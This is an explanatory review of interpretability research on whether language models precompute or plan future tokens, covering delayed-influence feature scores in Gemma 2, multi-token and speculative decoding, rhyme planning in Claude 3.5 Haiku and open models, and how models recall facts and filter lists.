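In the team's small model trained on children's stories, direct learning contributed more than pre-caching to how the model represented ordinary grammatical labels. This seems to conflict with the finding that formal features are often pre-cached, if "formal" includes syntax.

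They mostly concern different kinds of syntax. The labels in the small model described only the current word. The closest features in Gemma 2 are those for "An", for articles and determiners, and for French pronouns. All of them have very low scores, which agrees with the earlier result.

The high-scoring features concern larger structures, such as a class, a block of code or whatever follows a colon. The experiment on the small model used labels for single words and stories without code, so it couldn't have shown whether such structures need pre-caching. Colons also occur in prose, where they may introduce a list or a quotation. The colon feature's score of 756.9 therefore suggests that features with a delayed effect are not limited to programming, although the short description "colons or punctuation marks" doesn't show what the feature represents.

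The two measurements also cover different periods. The team tracked influence throughout the small model's training, while *Q* describes only the finished Gemma 2.

### Steering the model with high-scoring features

The descriptions cover what activates a feature, which can differ from what the feature makes the model write. Rofin and colleagues therefore ran a steering test that didn't use the descriptions. For each feature, they added its direction, multiplied by 10, to the residual stream at every token and had Gemma 2 generate 64 samples of 20 tokens without a prompt. They counted the punctuation marks in each sample and used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to classify whether it was code.

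Steering with high-*Q* features produced more code and more punctuation than average. Low-*Q* features had no such effect, even though many of them also respond to code. Perhaps a feature for class definitions changes what kind of text the model writes, while a feature for compiler directives only changes which word follows a directive. The second kind of feature would then have little effect on text without directives. The team did not test this explanation.

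They also used the steering results to split the features at the median amount of code or punctuation, and measured the spread of *Q* in each half. The table also shows the comparison based on descriptions.

| Basis for the grouping | σ in the more formal group | σ in the other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1.63 ± 0.03 | 1.23 ± 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Amount of punctuation when steering | 1.519 ± 0.025 | 1.351 ± 0.022 | 0.17 |
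| Amount of code when steering | 1.479 ± 0.030 | 1.428 ± 0.020 | 0.05 |

All three differences are in the same direction, but the one for code is small, and its confidence intervals nearly overlap. Splitting the features at the median may partly explain why the difference is small. Most features probably have little to do with code, so one or two chance samples out of 64 can decide which half they fall into. That would make the two halves more similar than actual groups of code and non-code features.

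The difference is clearer for punctuation than for code. This fits a link between *Q* and the structure of text in general, but punctuation is a crude measure because pushing a model hard in any direction can make it write nonsense full of symbols. A strength of 10 may be too much for some features. Rofin and colleagues don't describe a comparison with random directions, which would show how much code and punctuation the disturbance alone produces.

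### Is code just more predictable?

Alternatively, the pattern may come from the texts rather than the features. The team measured each feature in texts that activate it strongly, so it measured code features in code and features about poverty in prose. If one kind of text is easier to predict than the other, *Q* could differ even if the model prepared equally in both.

Higher predictability alone would not have this effect. What matters is how it varies from one token to the next. Take the earlier case in which removing a feature divides the odds of the correct token by ten, but now at all ten positions in the window. Although the feature supports every prediction equally strongly, its score depends on how sure the model was to begin with:

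| Confidence in the next token | Confidence in each of the nine tokens after it | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 9 |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 9 |
| 99.99% | 50% | about 7,400 |
| 50% | 99.99% | about 0.01 |

If the whole text becomes more predictable, the effects on the next token and on later ones shrink together, and *Q* stays at 9. If easy and hard tokens alternate, the same feature can score almost anywhere on the scale that Rofin and colleagues report. The two extreme cases in the table are invented, but they show that uneven predictability could widen the distribution in both directions, and Rofin and colleagues observed such a widening for formal features.

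Code offers many opportunities for this. In `import numpy as np`, the library name is hard to guess, but `as np` is almost certain after it, so a feature active at `import` could get a low score. In `range(17)`, the opening bracket is almost certain after `range`, but the number is not, so a feature active at `range` could get a high score.

Repetition explains the software licence feature's score of 1,853.5 at least as easily as the demands of a formal language do. Licence texts are prose, but many programs reproduce the same few licences word for word. A model that has memorised them will predict many next tokens with near certainty, so the score's denominator is likely to be tiny.

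This explanation has not been tested directly either. The paper doesn't report how confident Gemma 2 was at the tokens where the team removed features. Researchers could compare formal features with others at tokens matched for the model's confidence, both in the next token and in the rest of the window. If formal features still had the wider spread, predictability alone would not explain it. Without that comparison, the σ values show that formal features behave differently in the texts where they are active, but not that the model prepares code in advance more than prose.

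### Features that make later tokens readable

Rofin and colleagues tested whether high-*Q* features in Gemma 2 are the ones from which later tokens can be predicted. For distances of up to five tokens, they trained a linear map that turns a hidden state into a prediction of a later token, using the model's own unembedding for the last step. They then measured the angle between each feature's direction and the map's main input directions. A small angle suggests that the feature helps to predict later tokens.

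The features the map used most tended to have lower *Q* at every distance. The team calls this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation, that later tokens are readable mainly because the features needed now are also informative about them.

The result may partly reflect the training text. The map was trained on part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. A feature for class definitions is rarely active there, so it can improve the map's average prediction only slightly, even if it is very informative within code. Training a separate map on code would show whether high-*Q* features contribute more there. The difference between look-ahead and pre-caching also limits what a group of experiments can show about whether models prepare more for code.

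### Guessing several tokens at once

These experiments aim to make text generation faster. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues at Apple (2025) adapted Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, to guess several tokens in a single step. They added up to eight placeholders, called masks, to the end of the text and trained the model to fill them with the tokens that come next. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of additional weights, active only at the masks, and a small module that takes the previous guess into account when choosing the next.

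At each step, the model produces one token in the ordinary way and guesses up to eight more. The ordinary model then checks the guesses in order and keeps those before the first mistake, so each step yields 1 to 9 tokens.

With one mask, the number of tokens per step minus 1 is the share of guesses that were correct. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model produced 1.86 tokens per step, so 86% of its guesses were right. The last column of the table shows how many tokens per step eight masks would give if each further guess had the same chance *p* of being right. The formula is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*⁸.

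| Type of task | Benchmark | Correct guesses with one mask | Tokens per step with eight masks | Calculated from the one-mask result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | HumanEval | 86% | 5.35 | 5.3 |
| Math problems | GSM8K | 84% | 5.22 | 4.9 |
| Chat | AlpacaEval | 61% | 2.52 | 2.5 |
| Factual questions | PopQA | 48% | 1.91 | 1.9 |

With eight masks, the model wrote code more than twice as fast as chat. We would expect roughly this difference if the model predicts the token after next correctly 86% of the time in code and 61% in chat, and this advantage compounds over later tokens. The calculation comes close to the measured value in every row and almost matches it for code and chat, so the difference doesn't require a special ability to predict far ahead in code.

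Samragh and colleagues attribute the higher speed for code and math to "the increased predictability of future tokens". Their other results support this. The model produced 2.79 to 3.72 tokens per step on six benchmarks that test how it handles harmful or seemingly harmful requests, more than in ordinary chat. Like chat, these replies are largely prose, but refusals often use stock phrases.

The experiment also can't show where the model computed the information behind a correct guess. Each mask has its own column in the grid, with all the model's layers, and can attend to all the text before it, so the model may have first computed that information there. To count as preparation, the information would have to be in the earlier columns already. Showing that training on later errors put it there would require a version of the experiment that compares ordinary and myopic models.

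Samragh and colleagues offer some evidence that training added little new knowledge. The model stayed reasonably fast even when they reduced the additional weights to the smallest possible size, a rank of 1. They also gave an unmodified model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by simple placeholders. Each token of "two plus two equals four" was among the model's 200 most likely candidates for the correct position. This second result is weak evidence because most of those words are in the question.

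*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) goes further, drawing guesses for several later tokens from Llama 3 models without training them for it, again by adding masks to the input. The paper relates this result to Wu and colleagues' two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Either could make later tokens available, so the result doesn't favour one over the other.

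### When a smaller model does the guessing

In speculative decoding, a small draft model usually guesses tokens and a large target model checks them. Under the standard rule, given in *REAL Loss* (2026), the target model accepts a token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *q* is the probability the draft model gave the token and *p* is the probability the target model gives it. Acceptance therefore measures how well the two models' outputs agree, and does not show in which column either model did its computation.

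Code can lose its advantage when a separate draft model makes the guesses. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) paired a 1-billion-parameter draft model with a 7-billion-parameter target and collected 99,768 guesses from 200 prompts. Entropy measures the target's uncertainty about the next token, so lower entropy means more predictable text.

| Domain | Average entropy of the target (nats) | Average acceptance |
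|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.25 | 56.5% |
| Code | 0.89 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning | 0.89 | 53.2% |
| Math | 1.15 | 51.8% |

Code was the most predictable domain for the large model, but the small model's guesses did best in chat. A model that has identified a program's structure can easily predict some tokens that are still hard for a smaller model that has not.

In the Apple study, the large model made the guesses itself, using its hidden states, and code did far better than chat. Perhaps those hidden states contain information about upcoming code that a small model can't work out. The two studies don't establish this, because they used different models, prompts and methods, and Apple's model was trained to guess on a dataset that included code and math. Testing it would require comparing both kinds of guessing on the same target and the same texts.

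The speed-up for code can also vary with the draft model and the length of the output, because both affect acceptance. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) reports higher acceptance for languages with more available training data, and for larger draft models in every language tested. Code may benefit in the same way if the draft model was trained on a lot of it. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) found that acceptance falls as the output gets longer. In one case, the number of accepted tokens dropped from 3.7 over the first 10,000 tokens of output to 1.5 over the last 10,000. Samragh and colleagues stopped after 100 steps, so their figures apply only to short outputs.

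In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models from the start to predict several upcoming tokens at each position, with a separate output for each. The gains were especially large in coding. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, another programming benchmark, than a comparable model trained only to predict the next token.

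This suggests that ordinary training fails to teach models something useful about code. But the training that produced the higher scores rewards a column for predicting later tokens in its own outputs, while in pre-caching a column is rewarded for storing something that later columns will read. A model could get better at predicting later tokens without storing more for later columns, so the higher scores don't measure how much an ordinary model prepares in advance.

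### Other layers and models

The Gemma 2 result comes from one layer, and *Q* must depend on the layer. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry information to later tokens, so removing a feature there can change only the next prediction, and *Q* is zero for every feature. At earlier layers, there are more remaining layers through which a feature can affect later tokens, but the same information may also be able to reach those tokens from elsewhere. It is therefore an open question whether formal features have the wider spread at every layer.

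The tools to answer this question are public. Google DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, covering every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. A second release, which includes Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, covers every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Independent researchers do not seem to have repeated the measurement on any of these models yet. *On the Emergence of "Useless" Features in Next Token Predictors*, an earlier paper by Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, also analysed a large language model, but it is a forerunner of the same work rather than a replication.

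## Do models settle on later words before writing them?

Look-ahead requires only that later tokens can be read from an earlier hidden state. In planning, the model settles on a later word and chooses the words in between to fit it. Most evidence for look-ahead comes from ordinary text. Researchers often use rhymes to test for planning, because the last word of a rhyming line has to match a sound from the line before.

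### Reading later tokens from a single hidden state

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to recover several upcoming tokens from one hidden state of GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. They compared four methods:

- a linear map from the hidden state straight to a later token
- a linear map from the hidden state to the last-layer state that would produce the later token, followed by the model's own unembedding
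- a transplant of the hidden state into an unrelated, fixed prompt, such as a request to say more about something, from which the model then continues
- the same transplant into a learned prompt, which consists of ten vectors trained to bring out what the state contains.

Suppose the hidden state comes from the last word of "Madison Square Garden is located in". If the model continues the unrelated prompt with "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried that information. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, counting an answer as correct if it matches the token GPT-J would have written.

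| Method | Next token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the token | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to the last-layer state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

The linear maps get less accurate the further ahead they predict, but the fixed prompt gets more accurate from the second token to the fourth, probably because the team gave the model the tokens in between. When the model had to produce "City", it had both the transplanted state and the words "New York", and those words may be enough on their own. The state still seems to help, because the learned prompt was more than twice as accurate as a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it. A closer comparison would give the model the same words without the transplanted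 state.

The test also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This favoured predictable text, so the 48.4% is not an estimate for text in general.

Look-ahead in ordinary text doesn't reach very far in newer models either. *Where's the Plan?* trained linear probes on three models' continuations of passages from the Pile, a mixed text collection. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, they did about as well as a baseline that used only token frequency.

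### Which features does look-ahead depend on?

Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps of this kind on Gemma 2. They then measured the correlation between each feature's delayed-influence ratio *Q* and how much the maps use that feature. Their measure of use was the cosine of the angle between the feature and the map's main input directions, which is 0 if the map's largest components don't use the feature.

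If models could look ahead because they store information for later tokens, the map should rely most on features with a high *Q*, and the correlation should be positive. The breadcrumbs explanation predicts a negative correlation. Features that the model needs for the next token often also carry information about the token after that, so the map should rely on features with a low *Q*. The correlation was negative at every distance, which Rofin and colleagues consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

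The result explains where linear look-ahead comes from better than it shows how much the model prepares. A feature that matters at varying distances is of little use to a map for a fixed distance. For example, the depth of an open bracket matters when the bracket closes, which may be three or thirty tokens later. Depth alone is also a weak predictor of the next token, since the model has to combine it with other information first. Such a feature could be essential to the model and still contribute almost nothing to the map.

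### Rhyming words at a line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

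The team expected to find that the model improvised this line, choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end. To check, they approximated the model's feedforward layers with a 30-million-feature transcoder, a network that does the same computation through many features, few of them active at a time. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit".

Important features were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

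To test this account, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features in the original model and added a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word of the line, but only when they intervened at the line-break token.

Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the last one. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison "like a starving", which suits a rabbit. This meets both conditions for planning, because the early representation determines the last word and also shapes the phrase before it.

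It is less clear how often the model does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. Maar and colleagues add that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model is closed.

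### Planning and improvisation in Gemma 2

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested the same couplet on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using two criteria for whether a model about to write one token is planning for a later one. The criteria also apply to other tasks.

- Future-token encoding: the feature's direction, passed through the unembedding, ranks the later token among its top tokens (the top ten in the paper's examples).
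- Precursor influence: subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the token the model is about to write, changes at least one token between it and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token counts as improvisation. The team left a case undecided if the later token already appeared in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

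The chat version of Gemma 2 completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria anywhere in the line. Features that promote "habit" began to matter only at the last word, where features for the sound combined with others for compulsion, as in "had to grab". So models can produce a good rhyme by planning or, apparently, by improvising.

The team then examined 60 short Python problems that the chat model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element and wrote a call containing `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature for "1" was already active eleven tokens before the "1" itself. When the team suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma that introduces the sorting key, and the program failed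 its test.

Another case, in which the model computed the *n*th tetrahedral number as *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, shows how the criteria can go wrong. The team traced the model's plan for the "2" in *n* + 2 to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But the description of what to find comes after that word, and the causal mask keeps the state at "find" from using later words, so that state can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature made the model switch to a wrong recursive solution, so the feature has some effect, perhaps by helping the model write formulas or numbers in general. Digits are also common tokens, so a feature can have "2" among its top ten tokens without representing a plan to write it.

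The base model, which had no chat training, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the team suppressed the minus sign features, the model produced the right formula. The team concludes that chat training improves the choice between plans but doesn't create planning. However, the planning problems may also be harder, and the team selected only problems that the chat model solved, so the chat model could not score below the base model on either group.

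### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Rhyming takes several skills, so a model may fail at it for reasons unrelated to planning. Hanna and Ameisen also used simpler tasks, in which a short word must agree with the word after it. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant".

They tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, using Qwen3 models of different sizes. Since "a" is far more common, a model that always writes it will usually be right. The cases that require "an" are therefore the real test:

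| Model size (parameters) | Performance when "an" is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always chooses "a" |
| 4 and 8 billion | Improves with size |
| 14 billion | Correct in more than 80% of cases |

In a second task, small models fail even though they have the knowledge they need. The prompt says that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". Small models can do the subtraction but don't use the result when they choose the verb, so they write "there are 1 dog".

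Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace the features that contribute to the larger models' choice between "a" and "an". In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for accountants was active at "is" and activated other features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying these features had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the model chooses "a" by default.

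Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all other features frozen at their original values, to check whether the direction for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly because it resembles the direction for "an". The effect was much weaker, so most of it passes through features concerned with the article. This supports their view that the model works back from the noun to the article.

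This is planning over the shortest possible distance, since the planned word comes immediately after the article. It also seems less reliable in Spanish. In a version with "el" and "la", even the best models chose "la" correctly less than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features.

### Longer plans are rare in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a full rhyme. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that detect the approaching end of a line then made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound from there.

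To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but this didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers kept steering towards it and had the model write only the last word, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. They conclude that the models plan forward in this task, since an early representation affects the rhyme, but show no strong sign of working backwards from the rhyme to choose the words that lead up to it.

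The largest model sometimes prepared for a word a short distance ahead. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". In simple stories, steering with features like this sometimes produced a whole matching phrase, more often in larger models. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### A successful probe without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the experiment by Dong and colleagues in which a probe predicted which animal a model would introduce into a story. For Llama-3 8B, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer when choosing among four animals. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1.

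They then tested whether the model used this information. They paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced every layer's state at the last token of one prompt with the states from the other. If the model had chosen the animal at that token, it should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It switched in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

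So the probe could predict the animal from a state that had little influence on which animal the model chose. This may be because the state contains clues from the story's first sentence, and the model uses the same clues again when it names the animal. There is also little sign that the model chooses the earlier words to suit a particular animal, since a passage about a small, curious creature would fit many animals.

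The intervention replaced only the last token's state, so it doesn't rule out a plan stored at several tokens. But the result shows that an accurate probe isn't enough to establish planning.

### Where do open models keep the rhyme?

*Where's the Plan?* applies the same distinction to couplets. It defines a planning site as a place in the grid where swapping in the hidden state from a different couplet changes the rhyme. It compares the last word of the first line with the line break that follows it.

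For example, one prompt contains a line ending in "fright" and another contains the same line ending in "fear". The team runs the first prompt but replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from the second. If the model then ends the next line with "appear", the inserted state must contain information about the rhyme. The next table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when the team replaced one token's states at all layers. Each figure comes from 100 completions.

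| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models in the study, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used information at the line break. The others relied on the earlier rhyming word, even when a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break.

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, replacing one layer at a time showed that changing the last word was very effective in early layers but much less so from about layer 30. Changing the line break became effective at the same point, and its effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. By then, the model had copied the rhyme to the line break, and later tokens read it from there.

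Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of this copying. The team changed the last word, recorded these heads' resulting output at the line break, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

The evidence is strong that Gemma-3-27B uses the line break in these prompts, but there were only five prompt pairs. A steering experiment with ten rhyming sounds gave the same result for the largest model in each family. The team can't say why Gemma-3-27B differs from the others. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't use the line break.

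The experiment also tests less than the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It shows that the model moves a rhyming sound to the line break before the second line begins, but not that the model has already chosen a particular word or shapes the rest of the line to fit it.

### Is planning common even in small models?

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as universal, present even in the smallest. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged the hidden states for lines with each sound and took the difference between the two averages. They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the hidden state of a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the correct one.

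For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the team steered it towards the sound in "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The team also reports that when the model answers a question with a noun, steering changes both the noun and the words that lead up to it.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. In most models, steering worked at the last word of the first line, which already has the sound that the next line must match. Changing how the model represents that sound is much like changing the word in the prompt, so a model that selects a rhyme only at the end of the next line would respond in the same way. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning. *Where's the Plan?* describes it as the model relying on the rhyming word, and looks for a plan only at the line break.

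Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line lead up to the rhyme. They removed the line's last word and asked the model to complete it without seeing the first line. The model then had nothing to rhyme with, but every model tested still produced the intended rhyme sound more often than chance.

The two tests measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result for Qwen3. Words just before the rhyme can make the model more likely to produce the same rhyme again. For example, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, and a model could start preparing for "light" at "bathed" or even later. This result therefore supports some preparation within the line, but doesn't show that the model chose the rhyme before the line began.

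All these intervention studies are limited because a model may respond to information that researchers insert even if it doesn't normally use it. Suppressing a representation that is already there, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", gives better evidence of what the model does on its own.

### The results side by side

| Study | Model | Task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | Ordinary text | Read later tokens from one state | Second token correct in up to 48% of cases |
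| Rofin and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary text | Compare *Q* with use in look-ahead | High-*Q* features contribute less |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplets | Change word features at the line break | Planned words in about half of the poems |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma 2 2B, chat version | One of the same couplets | Encoding and precursor influence | No planning found |
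| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 60 Python problems | Encoding and precursor influence | 13 planning, 11 improvisation |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | "A" or "an" | Change features for the coming noun | Reliable planning only at 14B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | Couplets | Change the rhyming sound | Rhyme changes in larger models, but little preparation for it |
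| *Where's the Plan?* | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | Couplets | Replace the state at the line break | Clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Couplets and questions | Steer one early token | Planning reported in all models |

Size seems to help within a model family, but it isn't enough on its own. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break, even though the smaller Gemma-3-27B does. The myopia gap also grows with model size, which suggests that larger models prepare more, but the gap measures prediction loss, not whether a model has chosen a word.

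### Why look-ahead can be weak in models that plan

Look-ahead experiments average over large amounts of text, and most of it, unlike couplets, gives the model little reason to choose a word many tokens in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break. At that distance, probes on ordinary text did no better than word frequencies, but they did far better on couplets. As with features for class definitions, a map trained on mixed text would hardly use a feature for planned rhymes, because that feature would rarely be active in such text.

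The experiments also used different models. Rofin and colleagues studied look-ahead in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose chat version improvised the couplet about the carrot. Their result is therefore compatible with planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemma-3-27B.

Planning also doesn't have to involve pre-caching. At "is", the feature for "accountant" helps predict the next token, "an". A model could learn to represent the noun there for that reason alone, so the feature could arise through direct learning and have a low *Q*. Rofin and colleagues' experiment shows only that look-ahead depends less on features with delayed effects. It can't exclude plans that affect the next word immediately, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that look-ahead arises without implicit planning.

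Conversely, a feature that records an open bracket can matter mainly for later predictions without representing any particular upcoming word.

A rhyming word represented at a line break is a better candidate for pre-caching, because "rabbit" is little help in predicting whether the next line will begin with "His". But the rhyme studies examined models that were already trained, so they don't show how the representation formed. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues used also responds to the word "green" in ordinary contexts. Models may learn such features from ordinary contexts and then reuse them for plans.

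Hanna and Ameisen suggest why longer plans are rare. During ordinary training, the model always continues from the real text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the next input is still "an", so the mistake doesn't make the following words harder to predict. In reinforcement learning on its own text, a model has to continue from its mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage more planning. Testing the same model on the same couplets before and after such training would show whether it plans more.

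## Are facts and answers worked out before they are asked for?

In a couplet, the first line indicates what sound the model will need. But a text often gives the material first and the question afterwards. In "Beats Music is owned by", the name comes before any sign that the sentence is about an owner. When the model processes the name, it can either compute something general that would suit many possible questions or leave the work until the token where the answer is due.

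### Gathering facts at a name

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), complete sentences like this one. They used about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly.

Researchers took the hidden state at the last token of a subject's name, used the unembedding to rank tokens, and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half did. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In GPT-2, only about 4% matched when the average of the name's starting vectors was used instead, so the layers add most of this information. The early feedforward layers matter most, since switching off ten in a row at the name's last token reduced the share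 of matching tokens by about 88%.

The team blocked attention from the last token of the sentence to the name across several neighbouring layers, to find out when that token receives this information. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at lower layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about which fact is needed, such as the owner, before it receives that fact from the name.

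The model gathers related information in the name's state early, but it selects the specific fact, and perhaps sometimes looks it up, only when the fact is needed. When attention retrieved the answer, the answer's average rank in the name's state was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens, and attention moved it to the top. Some of the knowledge may also come from the attention heads that do the retrieving. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already linked the name to the answer.

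This early gathering may not be pre-caching. A text that mentions Iron Man is likely to mention Marvel soon, possibly in the next word, so a model could learn to represent such associations from next-token errors alone. Decoding hidden states with the unembedding also favours this kind of content, because the unembedding converts each state into a prediction of the next token.

Newer models may store facts in different components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early feedforward layers in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in models based on Qwen.

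### Marking list items early or late

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that one model can work out answers either in advance or when they are needed. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B short lists and asked it to pick the item that belongs to a category. The model was right 99.3% of the time whether the question came before or after the list, but it used a different method in each case.

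Take the list "carrot, apple, spinach" and the question "Which of these is a fruit?" This is what the model can store at each item:

| Item | Question after the list | Question before the list |
|---|---|---|
| carrot | root vegetable | root vegetable, no match |
| apple | fruit | fruit, match |
| spinach | leafy vegetable | leafy vegetable, no match |

If the question comes last, the model processes "apple" before the request for a fruit, so it can store only the word's general meaning. At the last token of the prompt, certain attention heads, which Sen Sharma and colleagues call filter heads, form a query that amounts to "is this a fruit?" and matches the key at "apple".

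To test this account, the team copied the query from a prompt that asked for one category into a prompt with a different list and question. In our example, copying a "vegetable" query into a prompt that asks for the fruit in "apple, bus, leek" should make the model answer "leek". Such transfers worked in 86% of cases and used only 79 heads, less than 2% of the model's total. When the team prevented these heads from reading the list, accuracy fell to 22.5%. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left it at 99.6%.

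If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result as a flag. At the last token, it then only has to find the flagged item. Copying queries between question-first prompts had almost no effect, which suggests that the model no longer relied mainly on the filter heads.

The team tested for the flags by replacing each item's hidden states with states for the same word in a neutral text. The new states for "apple" still encode that it is a fruit, but not that it matches the question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came before the items and stayed at 96% when it came after them.

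They also moved the flag to another item. Suppose the model reads our list after the question "Which of these is a leafy vegetable?", so "spinach" is flagged. We copy the states for "spinach" into a run where the question asks for a fruit, and replace the states for "apple" with unflagged ones from a run where it asks for a root vegetable. A model that relies on flags should now answer "spinach". In the actual experiment, they also replaced the states at the end of the prompt with those from yet another question, one layer at a time. When they did this in early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the flagged item rather than the answer to either question. When the question came after the list, moving the flags made almost no difference.

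The model can use the two methods together. Queries taken from prompts with the question first still worked in about 40% of cases when the team inserted them into prompts with the question last. The filter heads may therefore explain why the model answered nearly half of the questions correctly without flags.

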